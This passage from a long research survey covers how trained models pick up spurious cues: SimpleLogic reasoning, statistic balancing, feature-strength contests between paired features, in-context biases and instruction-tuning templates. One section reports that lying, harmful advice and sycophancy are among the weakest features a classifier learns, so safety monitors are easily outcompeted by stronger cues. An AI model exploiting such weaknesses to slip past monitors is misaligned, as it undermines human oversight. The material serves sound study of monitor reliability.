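| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

After training on both sets, the model no longer failed on either, but it failed again when the generator changed slightly. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, a paper from the same year, reports a similar pattern. Models trained on specially constructed hard problems could solve longer ones of the same kind, but did poorly on randomly generated ones.

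In the first two rows, the disagreement rate d from the opening section varies widely with the source of the data. At depth 6, the model's rule disagreed with forward chaining on 4.5 percent of new rule-priority problems and 42.7 percent of label-priority problems. The ambiguity was therefore only partial, whereas it was complete for the Spanish code. At that depth, the few rule-priority problems that separated the two rules were not enough to make BERT learn the right one.

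When disagreements are much rarer, no learner can reliably succeed. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two rules for comparing binary numbers, "left is at least as large as right" and "left is larger than right", which differ only when the numbers are equal. For random 16-bit numbers, that happens on average once in 65,536 pairs. The paper proves that if two rules disagree on a fraction d of inputs, every learner given fewer than 1/(2d) examples, here 32,768, has at least a 25 percent chance of getting one of the rules wrong. A generator that can produce every possible input may therefore leave some rules practically indistinguishable.

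### BERT could have represented the right procedure

By setting the weights by hand, Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps. This rules out the explanation that BERT is too small to do forward chaining.

In their construction, the first layer turns the text into a list of rules with three premises each, filling any empty places with a dummy premise that is always true. Each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. Its attention mechanism checks, for each premise, whether the matching adjective has already been proved, and returns a value between 0.8 and 1 if it has and between 0 and 0.2 if it hasn't. The layer then adds up the three values to get s and computes the truth of the conclusion as

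10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three premises are true, s is at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. If any premise is false, s is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the result is 0. The hand-built model solved every problem up to depth 10, using only a small part of BERT-base's parameters.

So the architecture could represent the intended rule, but training did not find it. Training can even remove the rule from a model that starts with it. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Van den Broeck in which a transformer's initial weights solved a logic task exactly, but its weights after ordinary training on examples of that task did not.

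### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a problem can make more statements provable, but it cannot make a provable statement unprovable. Logicians call this property monotonicity. In the invented problem, adding "If tall, then rich" makes "famous" True, but no additional rule could make "proud" False. As a result, problems with more rules tend to have more True answers. In the rule-priority data, 49.9 percent of queries are True in problems with 38 rules, and 92.7 percent are True in problems with 80.

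Having more facts also makes True more likely. A higher average number of adjectives per fact or rule (11/6, or 1.83, in the invented problem) makes True less likely, because longer rules have more premises to satisfy.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that such statistics are inherent in logical reasoning and will appear in any dataset not deliberately built to avoid them. That seems right for random generation, but monotonicity doesn't require it. Monotonicity compares a problem with a longer version of the same problem, so a generator can still give True and False queries the same number of rules. They show a strong tendency, but its exact shape differs between the two sampling methods, which would explain why a model that had learned it from one dataset failed on the other.

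### Balancing one statistic

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rule-priority data in which half the queries are True for each number of rules. Such balancing is hard with human-written data, as the previous section showed, but researchers can always generate more logic problems and discard the surplus.

Even so, balancing the labels requires generating many extra problems. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only about 170 had the label False. Keeping an equal number of True ones leaves 339 problems, so the dataset would contain very few large problems. To keep the original mix of sizes, Zhang and colleagues generated 5.6 million problems, ten times as many as they needed, and balanced only those with up to 80 rules. Balancing those with up to 110 rules would have required about 56 million.

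Accuracy at depth 6, in percent, was:

| Trained on | Rule-priority test | Balanced test | Label-priority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced rule-priority | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model lost 7.2 points on the balanced test. Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. The model trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points, although it had much less reason to use the number of rules. The balanced test is probably somewhat harder for other reasons, for example because it leaves out many large problems in which the query has several proofs. Still, this added difficulty doesn't explain most of the drop, or the 10.8-point gain on label-priority problems.

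Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers*. On label-priority problems at depth 6, accuracy was 50.0 percent without balancing and 57.2 percent with it, a smaller gain than in the original experiment. In both studies, most of the failure remained after balancing one statistic.

### Can a generator remove all the statistics?

Zhang and colleagues argue that balancing several statistics together is infeasible. Suppose that a share p of the problems with some combination of features are True, and p is above one half. False problems are then the scarce ones, with a share of 1 − p, and pairing each with a True one keeps 2(1 − p) of the total. The generator therefore has to produce 1/(2(1 − p)) problems for each one it keeps. The cost rises quickly with more features:

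| Features of the problem | Share True | Problems generated per problem kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| Also 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per fact or rule | 97.5% | 20 |
| Also 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

Other combinations may be even more lopsided, and there are countless statistics that nobody has thought of.

The calculation is correct for balancing by generating problems at random and discarding most of them. A generator can instead build problems in matched pairs. If the fact "kind" in the invented problem becomes "bold", Alice is no longer provably proud. The two versions have the same number of facts and rules and the same average length, so a program that uses only these counts gets exactly one of them right, as with Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments. This method discards no examples, and it also balances any unidentified statistics that the edit leaves unchanged.

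*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a generator that makes unprovable statements by corrupting a randomly chosen fact or rule in a valid proof, then shuffles everything so that position doesn't reveal the label. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses problems much like SimpleLogic's, with 4 to 128 rules and equal numbers of provable and unprovable queries. Its unprovable problems keep a rule that concludes the query but break the proof at one point, so a model can't succeed merely by checking whether such a rule exists.

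Edits can also introduce new clues to the label. In the example, no rule now uses the fact "bold", and nothing proves the premise "kind". Such unused facts and unprovable premises would be common under both labels in a problem with 60 random rules, but in a short one they could reveal the answer. As with Schwartz and Stanovsky's phrases, making every statistic uninformative would leave nothing to learn. A generator only has to remove the statistics that are easier to learn than forward chaining, and the argument from random sampling does not show that this is infeasible.

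### Written steps and newer models

BERT dates from 2018, and in these experiments it had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) explains that each round of deduction then takes up at least one layer, so longer proofs need deeper networks. This relies on the simplifying assumption that a layer can look up only one step. A model that writes down each new fact can look it up again later.

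Written proof steps also make the training data less ambiguous. The number of rules helps to predict True or False but not which rule to apply next, so each step is an additional label that a model can't get from the count.

How the steps are presented makes a big difference, though. Enström and colleagues trained BART, a small text-generating language model, to write whole proofs. When trained on rule-priority data, it scored 63.4 percent on label-priority problems at depth 6, and over all depths it did worse than BERT. They then trained BART to propose only the next rule, while an ordinary program checked the rule and updated the list of facts. This system scored above 99 percent at every depth on every test set, whichever training set was used.

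György and colleagues got almost the same result without the helper program. They trained a 10-layer transformer to write out the forward chaining, repeating the full list of known facts after each step. After training on rule-priority problems, it solved every problem of that type and 99.9 percent of label-priority problems, so accuracy no longer collapsed when the problems came from a different generator. Their problems were smaller than the originals, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules, and they don't report accuracy at depth 6 separately.

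Large models now solve problems of this depth without training on SimpleLogic. In *PrologMCP* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, got 99.8 percent on problems up to depth 5. GPT-4.1 with standard prompting stayed below 80 percent at every depth. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested much deeper problems. Most of its eight models declined sharply after depth 10, some nearly to the 50 percent expected from guessing, while GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to depth 16. A decline with depth is weak evidence of a spurious cue, because longer proofs also leave more room for ordinary mistakes.

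*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a generated test, allows a more direct check. Each question gives a paragraph of premises and a statement to label true, false or uncertain. Statements labeled true or false always appear in the paragraph in some form, while uncertain ones come from elsewhere. A simple program can answer "uncertain" when the statement is not in the paragraph, and otherwise choose between true and false from the wording of the negations. It scores 79.6 percent when given the generator's record of which statements appear. In a later revision, GPT-5.5 scores 88.8 percent overall and 83.2 percent on the questions that the simple program gets wrong. Llama3-70B, an older model, scores 64.6 and 49.1 percent.

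These drops come mostly from the type of question rather than from reliance on the cue. About nine in ten of the questions the program gets wrong have the answer true or false, and models do worse on those in general. On all the true and false questions, GPT-5.5 got 85.1 percent and Llama3-70B got 47.6 percent. Compared with those scores, the drop on the questions the program gets wrong is about 2 points for GPT-5.5 and zero for Llama3-70B. Half of the simple program is also sound logic, since consistent premises can't prove or disprove a statement they never mention. The flaw makes a third of the test too easy, but there is little evidence that it caused the models' errors on the rest.

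*Certify What You Plant* (2026) cites SimpleLogic as evidence that models learn the statistical patterns of a problem generator. It adds that a correct label and a valid proof don't guarantee that every step of the proof is necessary. A problem built around a six-step proof may also have a two-step proof, and a model trained on such problems could learn to look only for short proofs.

### False cues that reverse halfway

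In SimpleLogic the cues are a by-product of the rules. Researchers can also add false cues on purpose and control exactly how they relate to the labels. Phua (2026) does this in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* for the opposite task, in which a network infers a rule from labeled examples.

Each training episode is a table of 24 to 48 rows with 6 to 12 yes-or-no variables. The generator draws a random rule, such as "(a and not b) or c", fills in the variables by coin flips and uses the rule to label each row. It then adds three false cues. In the first half of the rows, each cue is 1 for 30 percent of the positive rows and 70 percent of the negative ones. In the second half, the percentages are reversed. The generator then shuffles the rows and keeps no record of which half each came from.

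Here is an invented table with eight rows, where the rule is "a and b". To make the pattern easy to see, the cue reverses completely instead of 70 to 30:

| Row | Half | a | b | Label | False cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
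| 7 | second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cue is always the opposite of the label in the first half of the table and always equal to it in the second half. Over the whole table, the cue is 1 in two of the four positive rows and two of the four negative rows, so it does not predict the label. With Phua's percentages, the chance that the cue is 1 is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5 for both positive and negative rows. Combining the false cues doesn't help either, because the chance that two of them are both 1 is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29 for either label.

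The design fails if the network can tell which half a row came from. If the column "Half" were part of the input, the rule "positive if the cue is 0 in the first half or 1 in the second" would fit all eight rows as well as "a and b" does, even though neither the cue nor "Half" predicts the label alone. Feng and colleagues' code words for SNLI worked the same way. Phua's generator has no such column, but if the same idea were applied to patient records from two hospitals, many columns would probably differ between the hospitals.

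Networks can learn combinations like this one, which has only two factors, the cue and the half. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained small networks on labels that depend on several hidden factors together, where no smaller group of the factors gives any information about the label. The networks reached high accuracy with up to eight factors.

The balance also holds only on average, because the generator does not ensure that positive rows are spread evenly over the two halves. Suppose a table of eight rows has just two positive ones, both in the first half. With complete reversal, the cue is 0 in both positive rows, 1 in the two negative rows of the first half, and 0 in the four negative rows of the second half. Every row with a cue of 1 is then negative. Such accidents cancel out over many episodes, so training does not consistently reward trusting the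 cue, but the cue can look informative within one short table.

The reversal covers only the three added cues. The share of positive rows, for instance, is still useful evidence about the rule. A rule with a single condition makes half the rows positive on average, while one that requires four conditions together makes one in 16 positive. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the generator picks each kind of rule.

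Phua's experiments don't show whether the reversing cues help. Phua removed several parts of the training objective one at a time, but never the reversal. In a separate test, Phua added up to 32 irrelevant variables that correlated with the label, and accuracy stayed above 92 percent. But Phua doesn't describe removing this correlation before scoring, so a network that relied on the irrelevant variables could also have scored well. Testing on data where this correlation is changed would show whether the network relied on them.

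## Classifiers trained on two features that always coincide

Phua's generator kept its false cues from predicting the label over a whole table. In contrast, a 2026 experiment on what its author calls feature strength tested which of two features a language model learned when both coincided with the label in every training example. One of the datasets was the Spanish code and English prose described in the opening section, and the model learned to classify it by language.

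### The 2 × 2 design

The author defined 37 features with two values each. Some concern style (Spanish or English, formal or casual). Others concern content (true or false claims, harmful or benign advice, correcting a user's mistake or sycophantically going along with it). The rest are marks that a program adds, such as the word "walnut", a random string, or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits (a becomes 4, e becomes 3).

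Any two features form a grid with four cells:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | training, class X | test |
| **English** | test | training, class Y |

Both features fit every label in the two training cells, but they disagree on every example in the two test cells. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 allowed passages for all four cells. The author trained classifiers on each diagonal of each grid, which makes 1,326 contests.

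Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, given a topic and a value for each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the two features separately. Both classes used the same pool of topics. Passages had matched lengths in the test cells but not in the training cells, so length may sometimes have been a third feature that fit the labels. It probably mattered little, because length predicted the winner of a contest barely better than chance (0.53 versus 0.50).

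The author turned the main model, a small open language model called Qwen3-1.7B, into a classifier in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights so that it outputs "X" or "Y" when given a passage and a question about the passage's category. A linear probe leaves the weights unchanged. It averages the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes the passage) over all the tokens and fits a weighted sum of these averages to the labels.

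### Scoring a contest

For each test passage, the classifier gives a probability for X and one for Y. The log-odds toward language are the natural logarithm of the probability of the label that fits the language, divided by the probability of the label that fits the kind of text. The feature difference, D, is the mean of these log-odds over the two test cells, measured in units called nats. Here is a contest with invented numbers:

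| Test cell | Label by language | Label by kind | Probability of X | Log-odds toward language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish prose | X | Y | 0.98 | ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 |
| English code | Y | X | 0.10 | ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 |

D is (3.89 + 2.20)/2, or about 3.0, so the odds favor language by about 20 to 1. Averaging the two cells cancels any general tendency to answer with one letter. A classifier that gave X a probability of 0.98 for every passage would get 3.89 in the first row and −3.89 in the second, so D would be 0.

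The author then gave each feature A a single strength, s(A), such that

D(A,B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result in the same way. Suppose language beats code by 3 nats, code beats lying by 5 and language beats lying by 7. No three strengths fit these numbers exactly, since 3 + 5 is not 7. The least-squares solution is 3.33 for language, 0.67 for code and −4 for lying, which gives differences of 2.67, 4.67 and 7.33, each off by a third of a nat.

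In the real data, 37 strengths had to account for 663 pairs. To test them, the author refitted the strengths with one pair left out, then predicted that pair's winner. The prediction was correct for 92.4 percent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 percent with probes. The results were also highly transitive, meaning that when A beat B and B beat C, A usually beat C. This held 98.4 percent of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7 percent with probes, compared with 50 percent if the winners were random. So the outcome depends mostly on each feature's own strength, and much less on the particular combination. A team that knew the strengths of its intended feature and a suspected cue could usually predict which one a classifier would learn.

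### Strong and weak features

Leetspeak and language are among the strongest features, and both show up in almost every word of a passage. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI are among the weakest. This is a problem for anyone building a safety monitor, which has to detect these weaker features.

In one contest between emotional tone and lying, a test passage explained in a flat tone that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. Every sentence was false, yet the fine-tuned classifier favored "not emotional" over the label that fits lying by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1. Exaggerating the losing feature like this moved fine-tuned classifiers toward it by 3.7 nats on average, which reversed 58 percent of the near ties but not the decisive contests, where margins were 10 to 30 nats. Probes moved by only 0.22 nats, and one contest out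 of 663 changed winner.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters may also be poor at recognising lies and bad advice. Fine-tuning the larger Qwen3.6-27B strengthened all the safety features, with a large gain for harmfulness and smaller gains for the others.

The ranking is similar across models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the rank correlation with four other models was 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. In a smaller check with 21 features, DPO and SFT also produced the same winners when the features' strengths differed substantially.

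### Why probes and fine-tuning disagree

The two methods do not rank the features alike (the rank correlation is 0.63), and a short calculation explains the probes' ranking. Let m be the average activation over all four cells, and suppose that feature A shifts it by a vector a in one direction or the other, and feature B by a vector b. The two training cells then average m + a + b and m − a − b, so a simple probe measures how far a passage lies in the direction a + b. A test passage with A but not B lies at m + a − b, and relative to the midpoint its score is

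(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations further, and a feature's strength is proportional to the square of its shift's length. If A's shift a has length 3 and B's shift b has length 2, the probe favors A by 9 − 4 = 5. The calculation assumes that the two shifts add up, which is only roughly true, but the measured shifts predicted the probes' strengths well.

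The averaged activations predicted fine-tuning much less well. A random string that occurs once in a passage hardly changes the average activation, but it was a strong feature under fine-tuning. The author suspects that a fine-tuned model can attend to a single informative token, while averaging dilutes it. Consistent with this, shifts in the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the fine-tuning strengths, compared with 0.63 for shifts in the averaged activations.

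A probe can still give useful warnings about a fine-tuned model. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Paduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to find spurious cues without counterexamples, and those cues persisted after full fine-tuning. But the feature-strength contests suggest that a probe on averaged activations would tend to underrate a one-word cue.

Probes also still work when two features are strongly correlated, as long as the correlation is not close to perfect. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that when probes were trained on texts in which concepts such as a science topic and positive sentiment were correlated, their performance fell sharply only once the correlation reached 0.9. At that level, two evenly split features agree in 95 percent of the texts.

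### Reversing the correlation

For some pairs, the feature the classifier learns depends on which diagonal of the grid it trained on, so strength is not all that matters. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. Reversing the correlation also changed which feature the model learned when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with the use of parentheses.

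This happened almost exclusively with fine-tuning. Probes don't show the effect because training on the other diagonal gives (a − b)·(a + b), which is again |a|² − |b|². The author found no explanation for the effect in fine-tuning. The affected features usually had correlated activations, but other pairs with correlated activations showed no large effect.

### Naming the wanted feature, or adding a third cell

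The prompts described so far do not mention what X and Y mean. An instruction can settle the matter without any new examples, because the labels fit both features but the instruction fits only one. The author tried prompts such as one to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contains, "ignoring every other property of the text". In the large majority of cases, this moved the fine-tuned classifier toward the named feature. The exceptions were mostly features that were already among the strongest, such as leetspeak, some of which lost ground. With the 27B model, naming worked even for lying. (Naming the *unwanted* cue in training prompts is a different method, which a later section covers.)

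Probes hardly responded to the instruction. It came before the passage, where it could influence how the model processed every later token, but the activations over the passage barely changed. The instruction evidently affects how the model answers and not how it represents the text. Someone who can't remove a cue from the training data therefore has more ways to correct a fine-tuned classifier than a probe.

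The author also added separating examples and found that their number mattered, not their share of the training data, as the survival calculation in the opening section would suggest. In a further test on all 663 pairs, the author added one whole test cell to the training data, labeled by the weaker feature. For the code classifier, this would be English code labeled "code", which would leave one wrong rule from the opening section's table, "either Spanish or code".

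Adding the third cell moved nearly every pair toward the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and classifiers got the remaining cell right in 69 percent of cases. They failed systematically when the rival feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 nats, mostly when the intended feature was a safety behaviour such as lying. The third cell made almost no difference when the rival feature was leetspeak.

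### The author's doubts

The author designed the experiments, but an automated AI research system and a coding assistant did most of the work. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80 percent chance of being right. No one reviewed the code in detail, although spot checks reproduced the main numbers. The biggest worry is the generated passages, only some of which the author read.

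Errors there would matter most for the claim about safety features. If some of the passages meant to contain lies were accurate, or their lies were hard to notice, lying would look weaker than it is. High transitivity does not rule this out, because a badly generated feature would lose its contests consistently. The Atlantic clockwork example shows that the result does not depend entirely on subtle lies, but lying's exact position in the ranking is less reliable than the general success of strengths.

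### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

An earlier paper, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023), also made two features coincide and then tested models on cases where they disagreed. It gave GPT-3 16 labeled reviews in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Every positive review ended with an exclamation mark and every negative one with a period, and the labels were just 1 and 0. On test reviews where the two features disagreed, the original GPT-3 followed sentiment rather than punctuation 98.3 percent of the time. Text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions, did so 99.1 percent of the time.

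They then tried to make the model use the other feature. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed it, in percent:

| Feature competing with sentiment | No help | Feature named in an instruction | Half the examples separating | Explanation after each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation | 1 | about 15 | 2 | 50 |
| Length | 1 | 19 | 24 | 57 |
| Film review or Yelp review | 8 | 99 | 99 | 74 |

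In the punctuation test with separating examples, eight of the 16 examples contradicted sentiment, but the model still followed sentiment 98 percent of the time, so it was not choosing among the rules that fit the examples. Si and colleagues suggest that learning from a prompt may partly consist of recognising a familiar task. Sorting reviews by sentiment is a far more common exercise than sorting them by their last character.

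The bias also depended on how the model had been trained. When entailment coincided with the genre of the text, the original GPT-3 followed genre 88.5 percent of the time, but text-davinci-002 did so only 34.1 percent of the time. Naming a feature in an instruction had little effect on the original model, which had not been specifically trained to follow instructions.

GPT-3 is obsolete, and these percentages don't carry over to current models. The experiment is still a useful test of what "simple" could mean.

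### Is the winner the simpler rule?

Checking the last character of a review takes one line of code, while judging sentiment takes a great many. If models favoured the rule with the shortest program, GPT-3 should have classified reviews by punctuation rather than sentiment. The theory can still fit this result if simplicity is measured by the extra description a model needs given what it has already learned, because GPT-3 already had a good grasp of sentiment. But then a "simple" rule is just one that is easy for the model to use, and simplicity becomes hard to distinguish from salience, which the opening section called availability.

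Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues report better evidence of a preference for simplicity in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025). They gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven bits with labels that fit both of two rules, "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits". On a new string where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 followed the copying rule. When the examples fit only the majority rule, it leaned toward that one, so its earlier choice was not just due to an inability to use the majority rule. However, the simple rule always used the first bit, and a tendency to focus on the start of a string would give the same result. Repeating the test with a rule that copies a different bit, such as the fourth, would help to separate the two explanations.

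Deora and colleagues also trained small transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends either on the one before it or on the previous three. The longer rule can reproduce any sequence that the shorter one produces, but models trained on both kinds used the shorter rule when it was enough to explain the sequence. Their explanation is Bayesian. Suppose half of all tasks come from a family of 4 simple rules and half from a family of 1,000 complex ones, and one rule from each family fits the examples perfectly. The simple rule has a prior probability of 0.5/4 = 0.125 and the complex one 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005, so the simple rule is 250 times as likely.

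This argument requires a learner trained on both families. Transformers trained only on sequences with the longer rule did not switch to the shorter one when it was enough. The preference for simplicity therefore came from the range of training tasks, not from the architecture alone. This makes it less safe to assume that a model will favour the simpler rule on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### Measuring salience in advance

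Explaining a classifier's choice of feature by salience is circular unless salience is measured independently of which feature the classifier used. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed such a measure in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They predicted a model's use of a feature from how easily a probe can extract the feature before fine-tuning and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it.

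*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuned models generalize better on relations whose answers a linear probe could already read from the pretrained model. When the fine-tuned models were wrong, their answers matched that earlier probe's answers more often than chance would explain. This suggests that fine-tuning builds on structure already in the pretrained model, although the evidence is correlational.

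The feature-strength contests support salience more than simplicity. For probes, the size of a feature's shift explains most of the ranking. For fine-tuning, the shift at the last token is a good predictor but doesn't explain the reversals. Simplicity, in the sense of a short program, is a poor predictor in both cases, because recognising Spanish takes a more complicated program than finding a fixed closing sentence or capital letters.

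### Two groups that share part of a table

In these experiments a pretrained model already knows something about the features. A group-table experiment with small networks that start from random weights removes this advantage. In mathematics, a group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into another, subject to a few laws. A table can list all the results. Take the numbers 0 to 3, once with addition on a four-hour clock and once with binary addition that never carries:

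| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 or 0 | 3 | 0 or 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 2 or 0 |

The two operations agree on 12 of the 16 entries. A learner that sees only those 12 can't tell which table is meant.

The researchers used two groups with 120 elements each, S5 and A5 × Z2, whose multiplication tables agree on 7,920 of 14,400 entries (55 percent). They trained 100 networks on all the shared entries, changing only the random starting weights. About 4 percent of the networks learned the whole table of S5, about 6 percent learned that of A5 × Z2, and about 90 percent learned neither.

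The researchers describe most of these networks as having memorised the training entries. That may understate what the networks learned, because networks trained on a random 60 percent of the shared entries always filled in the remaining shared entries correctly. They had learned something general, but it did not extend to the entries where the groups differ. When two known rules fit the data, a network may therefore learn something other than either rule.

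A split of four networks to six is not evidence of a preference, but a larger run did find one. Of 10,000 networks trained on the entries shared by the multiplication tables of two 24-element groups, S4 and A4 × Z2, 6.5 percent learned S4, 0.5 percent learned A4 × Z2, and 93 percent learned neither. In another pairing, the networks that learned a whole table always learned the one in which the order of the two elements doesn't matter, which seems simpler. But the researchers found no measure of a group's complexity that consistently predicted which group more networks would learn. Networks that learned S4 tended to have smaller weights and fewer effective parameters than those that learned A4 × Z2. Smaller values on both measures were also associated with lower training error, so the researchers could not tell which mattered, and many networks that learned neither group had equally low values.

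### How much is chance?

Training in the group experiment involved no randomness after the start, so the initial weights alone determined which rule each network learned. The researchers slightly disturbed the weights at various points in training and found that, from some stage on, this no longer changed which group the network learned. That stage came well before the network's answers showed which group it would be. One network briefly moved toward A5 × Z2 and then settled on S5.

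Chance affects some architectures more than others. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a task that a model can solve either by counting or by applying a hierarchical rule. LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while what transformers learned depended on the random seed and the training settings.

In the feature-strength experiment, chance affected the results mainly when two features were about equally strong. Retraining on the same data then sometimes changed which feature the classifier relied on more, and about 40 percent of the fine-tuning runs on these near ties failed, giving the same letter for nearly every passage. D is close to zero both for a classifier that ignores its input and for one that weighs the two features equally, so a near tie is worth checking by training with several seeds and measuring accuracy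 on the training cells.

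## Sentence patterns that stand in for the subject of a question

The classifiers in the previous section each learned one task, whereas instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks at once, each introduced by a written definition and usually a solved example or two. Developers hope the model will learn to follow instructions and so handle new tasks. But the inputs of each training task tend to look alike, so a model can often recognise the task, and the kind of answer required, without using the definition.

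Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested how much the instructions contribute, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters and a collection of 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks. In one experiment, they cut each task definition down to the list of permitted answers, so an instruction to answer "Yes" if a sentence answers a question and "No" otherwise became "Label: Yes. Label: No." Tasks with free-form answers got no definition. A model trained and tested this way did almost as well as one with full definitions. In another experiment, they gave the solved examples wrong answers during training, which made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task.

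Much of the benefit of tuning came from learning which answers are permitted. On classification tasks, the untuned model got 13 percent right and gave a permitted answer only 27 percent of the time. Training on a single item per task raised these figures to 43 and 97 percent. Guessing at random among the permitted answers gets 42.6 percent right. With 200 items per task, accuracy rose to 52 percent, so guessing in the right format would account for about three quarters of the gain.

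This is weaker evidence that tuned models ignore their instructions. The prompts with stripped definitions still contained two correctly solved examples, and the prompts with wrong examples still contained a definition, so the model could work out the task from what was left. Wrong examples at test time did lower the scores, particularly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?". Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on other instructions. When they removed the definitions, its score on free-form tasks, measured by overlap with a reference answer, fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so Alpaca was evidently using them.

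Larger models also seem to use more of the definition. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, retrained models on the same collection with parts of the definitions missing, and found that information about the permitted answers mattered most. After training a 3-billion-parameter model, they could delete about 60 percent of the definitions' tokens without reducing its score. But training with no definitions lowered that model's score by 9.4 points, compared with 4.0 for a model with 770 million parameters and 1.5 for one with 400 million.

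### Templates made of parts of speech

A prompt's grammar, like its permitted answers, is superficial information that can indicate what the prompt is about. If a program labels every word in a collection of texts with its part of speech, some sequences of labels recur. Researchers call these sequences syntactic templates. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) give the example of determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. This template fits both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which share only the word "a".

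Pre-training data contained 76 percent of the templates in models' writing, compared with 35 percent of those in human writing. The open model OLMo predicted templated text better than other text at its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of training. Models therefore learn templates long before instruction tuning starts.

Instruction tuning can tie a template to a subject. Flan, a widely used instruction collection, inserts items from each existing dataset into that dataset's own fixed set of wordings. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call a template spuriously predictive if it is much more common in one subject area, or domain, than in the data as a whole. Suppose a tenth of all questions are about geography, and a template appears in 90 percent of those but only 10 percent of all questions. Then 90 percent of the questions with that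 template are about geography, so a model can usually identify their subject from the grammar alone.

### Five versions of a prompt

To find out whether a model relies on a template, Shaib and colleagues write each prompt in five versions:

| Version | Example | Same template? | Same meaning? | What the answer "France" would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | yes | yes | that the model hasn't learned the task |
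| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | yes | yes | that it needs the exact training wording |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | yes | no | that it answers only when the meaning is right |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | yes | no | that it needs a meaningful question |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | no | yes | that it needs the template |

A model that always outputs "France" after "Paris" would pass all five, so the researchers also put "Paris" into a template from another domain. If the model relies on an association between template and domain, its accuracy should fall.

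### What OLMo-2 learned from one template per relation

For a controlled test, Shaib and colleagues built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia. Each fact connects two things by one of 17 relations, such as a place's country or a work's genre, and each relation has a single sentence template. The country template produces sentences such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", which the model must complete with "France". In the genre template, the work "evidently" shares "an established relationship" with its genre.

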